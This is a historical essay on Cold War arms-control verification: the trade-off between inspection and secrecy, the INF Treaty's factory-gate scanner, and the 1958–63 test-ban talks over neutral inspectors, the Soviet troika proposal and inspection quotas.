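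That conclusion depends on near-certain detection, which is plausible for missile silos but much less so for bombs that would fit in a cellar. It also depends on each government being a single actor that wants the best deal it can get. Harold Macmillan's former chief scientific adviser gave a reason to doubt this second assumption in a 1989 essay in The New York Review of Books. He had concluded from the test-ban talks that no standard of verification would satisfy critics who assumed the other side would cheat. Coe and Vaynman reply that such critics mattered only because the trade-off ruled out the intrusive inspection they demanded. This may be true of honest sceptics, but officials who wanted to go on building weapons could have found another objection.

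### Open Skies and the fear of bombing

President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955 called for the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange "complete blueprints" of their military establishments and to allow aerial photography. SIPRI cites documents showing that senior American officials genuinely feared a surprise attack, which mutual photography might have made less likely.

The same documents show that Moscow had reason to be afraid. The United States already had the weapons for a counterforce attack, which is meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used, but it lacked reliable information about where Soviet nuclear forces were. The Strategic Air Command's list of targets was growing rapidly, partly because poor intelligence encouraged what SIPRI's source called "creative guesswork". Aerial photographs would have removed the main weakness in American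 plans for nuclear war.

The Soviet Union would have gained much less from photographing the United States, because it already knew a great deal about the country. SIPRI judged that Moscow refused mainly because the plan was dangerous to the weaker side, and added that many people believed Washington had expected the refusal. The plan could have served the purposes that both governments saw in it, since photographs that reassured Americans that no surprise attack was coming would also have helped them plan one of their own.

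According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet government acknowledged a "contradiction" in its 1959 disarmament proposal to the UN General Assembly, between the need to give foreign inspectors access and the fear that their findings would be used against the host while it still had an army to protect. The proposal, which failed, would have tied the amount of inspection to progress in disarmament, so that the most intrusive checks would come when there was least left to hide.

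A top-secret paper written in 1963 for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reached a similar view of Soviet motives. It argued that Soviet leaders worried mainly that access to their country "might yield additional target information" and improve American chances in a counterforce strike. Their secondary objection was to any authority on their territory that they did not control.

This was an American inference, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had recently said much the same thing. He spent two days in July 1961 talking to John McCloy, who had sat on Acheson's committee in 1946 and was now President Kennedy's disarmament adviser. According to the Soviet minutes, translated in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), Khrushchev told McCloy that inspectors roaming the Soviet Union would give the American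 general staff what it had long wanted. He put them in the same category as aerial surveys and the American U-2 spy plane that his forces had shot down the year before. He said that checking disarmament should not help anyone to "choose targets for bombing".

Spy planes and satellites soon gave Washington many of the photographs that Open Skies would have supplied. After that, refusing to admit inspectors protected fewer secrets, though it still kept foreigners away from equipment inside buildings. Old suspicions lasted into the mid-1980s, when a Soviet military journal quoted by SIPRI dismissed Western proposals for greater openness as "legitimized espionage" to help target Pershing II and cruise missiles.

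### Counting the weapons that remain

McCloy and Khrushchev also discussed the narrower question of whether inspectors could look at the missiles each side kept after a treaty required it to destroy some. Moscow was willing to let inspectors watch the destruction but did not want them to look at the remaining missiles, and the two governments never settled the question.

McCloy objected that if a country starts with *a* weapons and destroys *b*, nobody can work out how many remain without knowing *a*. A country might declare 500 missiles and scrap 100 in front of witnesses, but unless the witnesses could count the rest, it might have 400 left or 700. It might also close three bomb factories under inspection and build three others elsewhere. McCloy said the danger would grow as disarmament went on, because one hidden bomb would matter enormously when everyone else had none.

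When McCloy asked Khrushchev how anyone could know how many bombs a country had kept, Khrushchev replied that finding hidden bombs was "impossible to do". He suggested destroying all the missiles, aircraft and launch pads instead, so that any remaining bombs would be useless. McCloy answered that a country could also hide missiles in forests or mountains.

Khrushchev offered unlimited inspection, with no veto, as part of general and complete disarmament, the abolition of nearly all national armed forces. Inspectors would check each stage as it was carried out, and once disarmament was complete they could go anywhere. "When there are no weapons, there is also no espionage," he said. Hardly anyone in Washington expected complete disarmament to happen. Partial measures were more realistic, but they worried Moscow. The US State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June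 30* reports a Soviet fear that Washington wanted to turn the talks towards isolated measures involving "control over armaments".

The dispute peaked that September in New York, where McCloy and the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Valerian Zorin, were drafting a joint statement of principles for disarmament talks. Zorin accepted the American text except for one sentence, which required verification that "retained armed forces and armaments do not exceed agreed levels at any stage".

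In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and Arthur Dean, the American negotiator in the Geneva test-ban talks, advised Washington to drop the sentence. They argued that refusing to sign because of one sentence would make the United States seem to be looking for a pretext. It could protect its position by restating the demand in a letter to Zorin, in its own disarmament plan and in public speeches.

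McCloy sent the letter on 20 September, the date of the joint statement. Zorin replied the same day that his government favoured the strictest control over disarmament but was "resolutely opposed to the establishment of control over armaments". The two governments had publicly agreed to abolish their armies, but they disagreed about whether anyone could count the remaining weapons during disarmament.

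Zorin's distinction between inspecting weapons being destroyed and inspecting those being kept had a military logic. Watching missiles being cut up reveals little that would help in a war, while inspecting missiles still in service could help a rival find and destroy them. But McCloy was right that a limit on weapons means little if nobody can check how many are left. Each government would have been unwise to sign without the condition its negotiator was defending.

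### Secrets that hid weakness

On the second day of the talks, Khrushchev gave McCloy another reason for keeping inspectors away (*Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy*, 1961, Wilson Center Digital Archive). If monitoring came before disarmament, he said, "You will see what we have", and the Americans might then lose interest in disarming. The English translation of the next few words is garbled, but they most likely mean that the Americans would find fewer Soviet weapons than they had expected.

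Khrushchev may have been making a veiled admission that the Soviet arsenal was small, though he never said so outright in these conversations. That reading would fit the facts. The United States was well ahead, although many Americans still believed in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. Khrushchev was also trying to force the Western powers to accept a new settlement in Berlin, and he told McCloy that Soviet weapons would destroy all of Europe if war came. Honest inspectors could have weakened this bargaining position considerably by counting the weapons.

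Soviet leaders spoke more plainly at the end of the Cold War. Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, wrote in his memoirs that opposition to inspection had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors in Europe would discover how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions there were and "see all that shame".

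Coe and Vaynman interpret Shevardnadze's remark as an admission of bureaucratic embarrassment. In their view, the generals were protecting their reputations more than the country, so political leaders could overrule them without much military harm. This is probably right about missile factories but less convincing about Akhromeyev's divisions, because NATO's planners would certainly have wanted to know which Soviet units were in poor shape.

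Britain, like the Soviet Union, wanted to hide military weakness from inspectors. In the early 1930s the Admiralty opposed international inspection because some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Ministers feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it if inspectors revealed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In both countries secrecy was valuable because others overestimated the military strength it concealed. An inspectorate can promise not to disclose a missile's design, but it cannot keep a small number of missiles secret if its job is to report how many there are.

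### What the Americans wanted to hide

The CIA considered the same problem from the American side in May 1951. Its paper *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* examined a hypothetical count, in stages, of all American and Soviet forces, including atomic weapons. The CIA concluded that the United States could gain more than the Soviet Union in the early stages, because the Soviet Union already had far more information about America than America had about it. Later stages would be more dangerous, since inspectors would get closer to the technology in which the United States led.

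The CIA proposed letting inspectors count weapons without studying them. Inspectors would have the freedom they needed to record numbers, types and sizes, but would stay away from performance data, factory processes, research and the details of new weapons. Each step would take place in both countries at the same time. The CIA recognised that these limits would reduce what the United States learned about Soviet forces, but thought the sacrifice necessary. It also doubted that the plan would work in practice. It assumed that Moscow would sign in bad faith and try to obtain information reserved for a later stage.

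In the full estimate, which Coe and Vaynman quote in part, the CIA described the aims of protecting American secrets and exposing Soviet ones as "largely contradictory". It also compared what each side would incidentally learn about the other's economy, training and maintenance. On atomic research, it expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection. The CIA therefore counted incidental intelligence as a benefit when Americans collected it and as a danger when Russians did.

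Washington still demanded inspection in public. In a compilation of verification proposals cited by SIPRI, 20 of 22 American proposals included intrusive monitoring, compared with 6 of 9 Soviet ones. These figures overstate American enthusiasm. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and leave it with the moral high ground. Such offers were so common that one historian called the practice "onus-shifting". For example, President Nixon told his SALT negotiators to make on-site inspection a condition if Moscow proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. His chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, wrote that Nixon must have known the condition had little or no chance of acceptance.

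Both governments made proposals they expected the other to reject. Soviet calls for general and complete disarmament were safe to make for this reason, as were American demands for inspection. But because American officials relied on the Soviet Union to keep refusing, they had little reason to plan for its acceptance. When a senator raised this problem, William Colby, a former head of the CIA, acknowledged it. He doubted that Lockheed, which built secret aircraft for the government, would like "Soviet colonels walking through their secret skunk works".

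### The INF negotiations

The question became practical in the talks on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach targets throughout Western Europe. In 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the planned deployment of American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe if Moscow scrapped the SS-20s. Moscow rejected the exchange as lopsided because it would give up existing missiles for ones the Americans had not yet installed. The American deployment began at the end of 1983, and the talks broke off.

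Satellites had been enough to monitor the fixed silos covered by the SALT agreements, but they could miss an SS-20 launcher that moved at night and stayed under cover. The United States responded by demanding inspections "anytime, anywhere", with access to almost any site that might be connected with missiles. Coe and Vaynman date this demand to the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, although the newspaper article they cite for it appeared in March 1987. Soviet officials rejected the early proposals because they believed inspectors would use the inspections to "discover the strengths, weaknesses, and vital characteristics of Soviet weapons".

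In the late summer of 1986 Shevardnadze began arguing to the military that the inspections the Americans wanted were "harmless enough". At the Politburo meeting where Akhromeyev spoke of shame, Oleg Grinevsky, who headed the Soviet team in talks on European security, argued that inspection would also let the Soviet Union see more of American forces. The political leaders outvoted Akhromeyev, who then had to discuss inspections with the Americans himself. For the Reykjavik summit that autumn, Gorbachev's advisers prepared proposals on inspecting missile factories.

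By 1987 the Soviet Union was asking for more inspection than the United States. In April, Gorbachev proposed highly intrusive measures to US Secretary of State George Shultz. Yuli Vorontsov, the head of the Soviet delegation, pointed out that the Americans wanted to send inspectors only to the factory gates, while his government would let them inside. Coe and Vaynman suspect some of these offers were bluffs, as many American ones had been, though the internal papers show that Soviet officials took inspection seriously.

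Once a treaty was likely, American officials had to consider what Soviet inspectors with a right to go anywhere might learn about stealth aircraft, advanced radar or the methods of American arms factories. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspection. Officials nicknamed the original demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it might have entitled Soviet inspectors to visit a breakfast-cereal plant. William Burns, the head of the arms control agency, told Congress in 1988 that such inspections would have put American security at unnecessary risk.

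Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator of the INF Treaty, wrote in his memoirs that the closer the United States tried to get to complete certainty about Soviet behaviour, the more it had to expose its own sites that had nothing to do with the treaty. Washington settled for inspections at a fixed list of missile sites and a single factory gate on each side. Everyone understood that the Soviet Union might be able to hide some violations under these rules, but the Americans accepted that risk because it was smaller than the risk of letting Soviet inspectors go anywhere.

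#### The scanner at the factory gate

The Soviet factory that had produced the SS-20, which the treaty banned, would go on producing the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles looked alike from outside, and according to Coe and Vaynman their first stages were identical. An inspector who opened every canister leaving the plant could have told them apart, but would also have learned a great deal about the SS-25. The Americans would not have accepted such an inspection at their own plants.

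The US Defense Department asked Sandia National Laboratory for ideas on monitoring factory gates in late 1983. Sandia began working on specific designs in 1986 and built a full-scale site to test them. The equipment eventually chosen for the Soviet plant used a kind of X-ray to measure part of a missile through the wall of its canister. Because the second stages of the SS-20 and the SS-25 had different dimensions, a limited image could show whether a banned missile was inside without anyone opening the canister.

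The scanner, called CargoScan, applied the CIA's 1951 idea of counting items without studying them, but people who distrusted each other still had to run it. American experts had to explain the technology to their Soviet counterparts, and after the treaty took effect, Soviet officials complained that the scanner was recording images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

The argument about secrets continued almost to the signing. In November 1987, with the missile limits already settled, senior officials from both sides were still meeting over verification. Participants recalled that the most contentious issue was an American wish to exclude some American sites from inspection. The New York Review of Books essay reports that inspections caused little fuss in the treaty's first year, when American inspectors watched the destruction of 945 Soviet missiles and Soviet inspectors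 watched the destruction of 324 American ones.

#### Why Moscow changed its mind

Coe and Vaynman see the treaty as support for their model. The weapons were much the same in 1987 as in 1983, but both governments had come to think that inspection would do them less harm, which made an open deal possible. They cite a Soviet account in which several agencies reviewed the old fears of inspection and found them exaggerated.

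This explanation is hard to disprove, because if the severity of the trade-off is whatever leaders believe it to be, any change of policy can be described afterwards as a reassessment. The theory is stronger where the danger itself changed, as it did when Washington replaced access to any site with a fixed list of sites and a scanner.

The scanner alone cannot explain why Moscow changed its mind. Gorbachev's colleagues overruled Akhromeyev in August 1986, while Sandia was still working on designs, and Vorontsov later offered to let inspectors inside the plants, which would have left a scanner at the gate with very little to protect. According to the New York Review of Books essay, accepting inspection was a political decision "taken at the highest level", and officials left to themselves could have discussed verification forever. Jane Vaynman has since given domestic politics more weight.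 She argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), according to New Books Network's page on the book, that the uncertainty created by a new leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible.

Gorbachev probably wanted an agreement enough to question what his generals told him about secrecy, and found much of it unconvincing. The review by the Soviet agencies then made his decision easier to defend. American officials had proposed inspections they expected the Soviets to reject, and were alarmed when the Soviets accepted. For the Americans, the narrower inspection rules mattered more.

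### Whether neutral inspectors would have been safer

The espionage objection applies to inspectors in general, not just to a third-party inspectorate. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would find bombing targets for the United States, and American officials feared that they would carry industrial secrets back to Moscow. The rival's own officers were the most obvious suspects, yet both governments accepted them as inspectors in 1987.

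In principle, inspection by a neutral body would have been safer than inspection by the rival. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could have full access to a country and report only whether it was complying, which would remove the trade-off between verification and secrecy. A neutral inspector at the Soviet missile plant could have opened every canister and told Washington only that no SS-20s had come out.

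The arrangement works only if both governments trust the inspectors to report violations and keep everything else secret. Khrushchev told McCloy that he could not trust Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN secretary-general, or anyone else who might act as master in his country on the West's behalf. Later events in Iraq showed that this fear could be reasonable. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, recount that the CIA penetrated the UN teams searching Iraq for forbidden weapons in the 1990s and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting against Saddam Hussein. Iraq had stopped its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him.

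An international staff would also have included people from many more countries. Knowledge of how an American warhead worked could have been far more useful to an inspector whose country was trying to build its first than to a Soviet officer, whose country already had thousands. Both superpowers wanted to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, so they shared a reason to keep outsiders away from warheads even if they were willing to show something to each other. This reason applies much less to counting missiles in sealed canisters or watching a factory gate.

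Governments could reduce these risks by limiting what any inspector saw. The scanner let American inspectors check for the SS-20 without seeing the details of the SS-25, so it protected secrets as the neutrality of international inspectors was supposed to. A neutral team could have operated the same machine. Secrecy therefore explains why the Soviet Union kept inspectors out for so long and why the United States retreated from "anytime, anywhere", but it is a weak reason for preferring the rival's inspectors to neutral ones.

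Intelligence services did have one reason for that preference. Grinevsky had recommended inspection to the Politburo partly because Soviet officers could see American forces, and in 1951 the CIA had hoped to learn more than it gave away. An inspectorate that answered only yes or no would have protected each side's secrets, so neither side could have used inspection to gather this intelligence.

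## The search for neutral inspectors in the nuclear test-ban talks

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed on several articles of a treaty that would have created an international control organisation, with foreign specialists living at listening posts inside all three countries. This was the closest the superpowers came during the Cold War to accepting a third-party inspectorate for their own nuclear weapons programmes. The talks failed, and the treaty the three countries signed in 1963 did not provide for inspectors.

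Fallout, the radioactive dust that open-air explosions spread around the world, created public pressure for a ban. A ban would also slow the development of new warheads, so each side wanted to be sure that the other was not testing in secret. Explosions in the air were fairly easy to detect from abroad, but an explosion deep underground shakes the earth much like a small earthquake. Most of the argument about inspectors concerned tremors that nobody could identify as one or the other.

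### The experts' network

In July and August 1958, scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. The CIA official Herbert Scoville recounts in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that they settled on four basic methods. Control posts would record pressure waves in the air and the sea, collect radioactive debris, detect the radio pulse that an explosion gives off, and measure seismic waves.

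The seismic method determined the size of the network. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it in some directions and pulls it in others. If several stations around a tremor record which way the ground first moved, analysts can often rule out an explosion. The experts agreed that at least five stations had to receive a clear signal.

The two sides first tried to design a system that could identify explosions of one kiloton, equal to a thousand tons of TNT. The Western scientists calculated that this would take about 650 stations. The Soviet side proposed 100, then suggested filling the gaps with existing seismic stations, but the Western scientists objected that a government could easily falsify its own records. The West then proposed designing for five kilotons instead, which required 160 to 170 land posts by Western criteria and 130 by Soviet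 criteria. The Soviet delegation accepted the Western figure shortly before the conference ended. About ten ships would cover parts of the oceans.

Each post would need about 30 specialists as well as supporting staff. The Soviet Union would have 15 to 20 posts, and therefore about 450 to 600 specialists. The network would also need posts in China, but *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that the American delegates had instructions not to mention the People's Republic.

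Even this network would have left 20 to 100 tremors a year that could have been explosions of five kilotons or more. The experts agreed that inspectors would have to visit the sites. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, they expected a team to search 40 to 80 square miles, because the instruments could not locate a tremor more precisely. The team would look for fresh tunnels, recently used mine shafts and the supplies a test requires. If the evidence was strong enough, the team might drill hundreds of feet down for a radioactive sample.

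Scoville thought the Soviet delegates had made three large political concessions by accepting the posts, the principle of inspection, and occasional flights over Soviet territory to collect debris. The aircraft would be Soviet, with foreign observers on board. Many of the Americans had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a system it could evade. Scoville changed his mind because the Soviet side kept pressing for one that worked down to one kiloton, which would have made cheating harder. He predicted that Moscow would openly abandon a ban rather than risk being caught violating it. In September 1961 Moscow openly resumed testing, after both sides had informally refrained for nearly three years.

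The experts' agreement did not last long. On 5 January 1959 the American delegation told the Soviet delegation that new data from underground tests in Nevada the previous October showed that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had believed. The United States would therefore no longer be satisfied with the network that the Soviet Union had reluctantly accepted.

### Staffing the posts

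The experts had left the politics to diplomats, who began meeting in Geneva on 31 October 1958. Semyon Tsarapkin, the chief Soviet delegate, wanted the three powers to agree to stop testing before they argued about control. In a speech quoted by SIPRI, he compared the Western approach to quarrelling over brands of mothballs for a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. But at the end of November he agreed that the treaty would include the main rules on control.

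The two sides disagreed sharply about who should staff the control posts. Jacobson and Stein describe the first Soviet plan, under which citizens of the host country would run each post, with a single "controller" from the other side. The Western powers wanted an international staff. They feared that Soviet staff would report whatever their government told them to.

By February 1959 this disagreement had brought the conference to a standstill. *Deadlock at Geneva*, a newspaper report from that month in Papers Past, describes the Soviet delegates asking how they could be sure that international staff would not falsely accuse their country or cover up cheating by the United States or Britain. The American and British delegates answered that only international staffing could make the system trustworthy.

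A British minister told Parliament that the Soviet plan would also exclude people from neutral countries from the posts, while Britain had proposed giving them a considerable share of the jobs (Hansard, 1959). Moscow therefore preferred one official from a hostile country to a group of officials from neutral ones. This makes sense if a government worries about what foreigners will see. Soviet officials could easily watch a lone American among 30 Soviet technicians, and they would know whom he worked for. Twenty Swedes and Indians would see much more, and Soviet officials would have to guess who received their reports.

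Over the next two years the delegations moved towards drawing a third of each post's technical staff from the Soviet Union, a third from the United States and Britain, and a third from other countries. Neither side would have had to trust the neutrals completely, because its own people would have worked beside them. The number of posts was also becoming manageable. In 1960, according to a report in Papers Past, Tsarapkin objected to a British plan for 20 posts on Soviet territory and said 15 would be enough, which was within the range the experts had discussed.

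### Running the organisation and ordering an inspection

The Western powers proposed a chief executive, a small commission and a conference of all the treaty's members. They wanted the organisation to act automatically where it could, using technical criteria written in advance, and to decide most other questions by majority vote. The Soviet plan had neither a conference nor a chief executive, and it required all three nuclear powers to agree on every important decision. According to Jacobson and Stein, the West feared that the East could obstruct the organisation, while the East feared that the West could use it against them.

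In December 1958 the delegations agreed on a single chief executive, called the Administrator. The Soviet side agreed only after David Ormsby-Gore, the British delegate, assured it that the Administrator could not send inspectors to an unexplained underground event without specific instructions from the commission. The three nuclear powers would have permanent seats on the commission, and the conference would elect four other members to two-year terms.

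The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had not agreed how to choose the commission's four elected members or how it would vote. A majority of the seven members would take four votes, so the United States and Britain, with one seat each, would need the support of two elected members, while the Soviet Union would need three. The Soviet Union had been losing such votes in the UN since 1946. In late 1959 it proposed a commission with three members from each side and one neutral. The Western powers responded in March 1961 by proposing four from each side and three neutrals.

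The right to order an inspection was harder to settle. Suppose several posts recorded a tremor in Kazakhstan that none could identify as an earthquake. Under the original Soviet plan, if Moscow refused to let a team visit, the commission could only report the disagreement to the treaty's members and the Security Council. The Western delegates were vague about procedure but clearly wanted the organisation to be able to obtain proof, which in practice meant going to the site.

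Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, suggested on a visit to Moscow early in 1959 that each side have a fixed number of inspections a year, which it could use on any suspicious events it chose without asking permission. Khrushchev took up the idea that April. The quota would remove the need for a neutral majority to decide whose suspicions were reasonable, but the two sides would still have to agree on the number.

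### The Congo and the troika

When the talks resumed on 21 March 1961 after a break of several months, Tsarapkin withdrew his government's consent to a single Administrator. He proposed instead a council of three, with one member each from the Soviet bloc, the West and the uncommitted countries, which would act only if all three agreed. The proposal became known as the troika, after the Russian three-horse carriage.

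Khrushchev had already demanded a troika at the head of the United Nations because of a quarrel with Dag Hammarskjöld over the Congo. In July 1960 the Security Council had authorised Hammarskjöld to give military help to the newly independent country's government. That government broke apart in September, when President Joseph Kasavubu and Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba each tried to dismiss the other. UN officials closed the main airports and the radio station in the capital to prevent bloodshed, but this hurt Lumumba, whom Moscow supported, much more than Kasavubu. Lumumba's enemies captured him and killed him in January 1961.

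In *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, his May 1961 lecture at Oxford, Hammarskjöld (1961) explained how hard it had been to stay out of the Congo conflict. The core of his mandate was a single paragraph that required him to act in consultation with the Congolese government. This gave him little guidance once rival groups, each backed by different UN members, claimed to be that government, because almost anything he did, including doing nothing, would have helped one of them.

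Soviet anger about the Congo was therefore understandable even if Hammarskjöld had behaved honourably. But his job was very different from that of a test-ban Administrator. Hammarskjöld had to make political choices during a civil war, under instructions that hardly anyone had thought through. The Administrator would mainly have hired staff, maintained instruments and carried out inspections under rules agreed beforehand. He would have had some discretion, especially in appointments, but far less than Hammarskjöld had.

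American officials thought the troika would make the control organisation useless. In a memorandum of April 1961, reproduced in the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, John McCloy called it "in effect, a nullification" of independent inspection. He also feared it would set a precedent that could paralyse verification of any later disarmament treaty and encourage the Soviet campaign against the UN's secretary-general.

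McCloy's objection was sound. A unanimity requirement protects guilty countries as well as innocent ones facing a biased majority. If the Soviet Union had tested a bomb underground, the Soviet member of the council would have had a strong reason to block an inspection, and the Western member could have done the same for an American test. The neutral member, who was supposed to make the council fair, could also have blocked an inspection but could not have ordered one without the agreement of the other members.

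Khrushchev told McCloy in July 1961 that the Congo had changed the Soviet position and that there would be no agreement without a troika. McCloy had suggested that the real cause was pressure from China, which was working on its own bomb, but Khrushchev denied it. The Soviet minutes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive also show him complaining that France, an American ally, was still testing and that his own weapons designers were pressing him to let them test.

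The Congo crisis probably explains the Soviet demand for a troika, but not the general hardening of the Soviet position. Moscow had accepted a single Administrator in 1958 and rejected one only after its quarrel with Hammarskjöld. But Soviet delegates had questioned the honesty of international staff in February 1959, before the crisis. In April 1961, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the American delegation reported that the Soviet side had not moved from the positions it had held since the previous spring's summit in Paris. That summit collapsed in May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and two months before UN troops reached the Congo.

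### "No neutral men"

Khrushchev defended the troika on philosophical grounds in an interview with the American columnist Walter Lippmann on 10 April 1961, at his villa on the Black Sea. Seven weeks later at Oxford, Hammarskjöld, who placed the interview in Moscow, quoted Khrushchev from Lippmann's article as saying that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". The exact wording depends on Lippmann's account, but there is little doubt that Khrushchev held the view. He expressed it to President Kennedy in Vienna that June. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kennedy told congressional leaders that Khrushchev had insisted on the troika because there was no such thing as a neutral person.

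Hammarskjöld conceded part of the argument at a press conference two weeks after the lecture. He said that anyone worth anything has ideals and attachments, so perhaps no individual is neutral, but that a person of integrity could set them aside while doing a job. The result would be "neutral action by the right kind of man". This is a good description of how judges and referees work, but it is less helpful to a government that has to decide in advance whether a particular stranger is the right kind of man, and that may suffer badly if it guesses wrong.

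Hammarskjöld noticed that non-communists shared Khrushchev's distrust of international civil servants. In 1952 and 1953 American authorities, suspecting communist sympathies, had conducted much-publicised investigations into the loyalty of US citizens working for the UN. He said these investigations relied largely on inference.

### The American experience in Korea

American officials had also seen an inspectorate of supposedly neutral countries fail. The armistice that ended the fighting in Korea in July 1953 barred both sides from bringing in additional troops or new kinds of weapons. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to monitor compliance with teams at five ports of entry in the North and five in the South. The armistice defined a neutral country as one whose forces had not fought in Korea. The American-led UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Koreans and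 Chinese nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia.

Poland and Czechoslovakia were communist allies of the Soviet Union. Their officers generally resisted investigations in the North that the Swedes and Swiss wanted, and with two votes on each side the commission could not overrule them. American commanders complained that the North was bringing in aircraft undetected while communist officers toured southern ports and collected intelligence. In June 1956 the UN Command made the teams leave the South. A year later it announced that it would no longer observe the limits on new weapons.

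The complaints were also convenient, since American commanders wanted to modernise their forces in Korea and the limits restricted this. But the Swedish and Swiss governments were frustrated with the commission too. Its history gave Americans a reason to distrust any body in which the communist side could block an inspection, as it could have in the troika.

Korea also led Americans to believe that there were "no neutral men". The armistice classed Polish officers as neutral, but Americans regarded them as agents of Moscow. Khrushchev said much the same about Hammarskjöld, a Swede who he believed served the West.

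### Whether rules could make up for biased people

Everyone has loyalties, but that alone does not support Khrushchev's conclusion that no inspectorate can be fair. Whether an inspector's loyalties do harm depends on what the inspector can do.

Bias among the staff of a control post was a manageable problem. Tsarapkin's colleagues had asked what would prevent international technicians from inventing a Soviet test or hiding an American one. Much of this fraud would have been detectable, because seismic waves from an explosion reach stations in many countries and a forged record from one post would not match the others. The organisation could also have sent copies of every recording to all the governments for their own seismologists to check, as happens under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996. With Soviet, Western and neutral technicians working in the same room, anyone falsifying a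 record would have needed accomplices from rival countries. These checks would not have stopped a technician from spying on his surroundings, but that is a problem of secrecy rather than bias, because even a technician who read every seismogram honestly could spy.

Bias in voting was more serious. No arrangement of seats is neutral. A Western majority favours the West, and a requirement for unanimity favours whichever side is hiding something. Equal blocs with three neutrals let the neutrals decide, so each side will court and threaten them. The best remedy was to put fewer decisions to a vote. Technical criteria could determine which tremors were suspicious, and Macmillan's quota would have let the government that suspected a test choose the site to inspect. With both in place, the commission would mostly have dealt with budgets and appointments.

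Inspectors' neutrality did little to secure them access. An impartial Swedish inspector in Korea learned nothing if he could not get to the airfield. A test-ban inspector would likewise have depended on the host country to let him in promptly, take him to the right valley and allow him to drill. Rules about staffing and voting could not overcome a government's refusal to open its territory.

The claim that there were "no neutral men" was a reasonable objection to giving one official the sort of powers Hammarskjöld had in the Congo, but a poor one to an organisation that recorded earthquakes. Soviet behaviour over the next two years suggests that Moscow did not consider neutrality impossible.

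### The eight-nation memorandum

After resuming its tests in September 1961, the Soviet Union proposed a ban that each country would monitor with its own instruments, without international inspection. The three-power conference broke up in January 1962. In March the talks moved to a new disarmament committee in Geneva, which included eight countries that belonged to neither alliance: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt).

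In a joint memorandum of 16 April 1962, these eight proposed building on existing national seismic stations instead of creating a new network of foreign-staffed posts. An international commission of a few highly qualified scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, would collect and analyse the data. If the scientists could not explain a tremor, the country where it had occurred would be obliged to give them the facts they needed to identify it, and "could invite" the commission to visit the site.

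The memorandum by the eight did not make clear what would happen if the country invited nobody. The Soviet Union accepted the memorandum as a basis for negotiation and read it to mean that inspection was voluntary. The United States and Britain accepted it only as one basis among others. They argued that an obligation to supply the necessary facts was worthless unless it included letting inspectors in when there was no other way to establish those facts. The eight never issued an agreed interpretation, and they probably could not have written a joint text without the ambiguity.

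The Soviet reading was closer to the text, since "could" does not normally express a duty. But the memorandum might have worked better than its critics allowed. It left every party free to decide what to do about the treaty after hearing from the commission. A government that turned away a panel of Indian and Swedish scientists after a suspicious tremor would have given the others a good excuse to resume testing. The Americans, though, wanted proof more than an excuse to test, and they expected a refusal to lead to months of argument in which only the cheat was testing.

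The Soviet response is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "no neutral men". A year after Khrushchev declared that impartial officials did not exist, his government was willing to negotiate about an inspectorate made up entirely of scientists, perhaps all from neutral countries and with no troika above them. The scientists would analyse data and publish conclusions about Soviet behaviour, so a biased scientist could certainly have embarrassed Moscow, but they could not enter the Soviet Union without an invitation.

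### Three inspections or seven

The Western powers went on demanding compulsory inspection in any ban that covered underground tests. By then the dispute had narrowed to the number of inspections. According to the New York Review of Books essay by Macmillan's former scientific adviser, the United States first demanded up to 20 a year. The Soviet Union offered three in July 1960. In May 1961 the Western powers suggested between 12 and 20, depending on the number of unexplained tremors.

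On 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. He also offered to allow three sealed, automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory, which would need hardly any foreign staff. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that a few inspections would be enough, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. According to the adviser's essay, however, Khrushchev agreed on three with Macmillan and assumed the Americans had secretly consented. Moscow had already named three in 1960, so neither misunderstanding is needed to explain why Khrushchev chose that number, though either would explain why he expected it to be accepted.

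In February 1963 the United States came down to seven. Neither side moved again.

Suppose that 50 unexplained tremors occur in the Soviet Union in a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that the Americans choose sites to inspect at random.

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting a particular test | Chance of visiting at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 28% |
| 7 | 14% | 55% |
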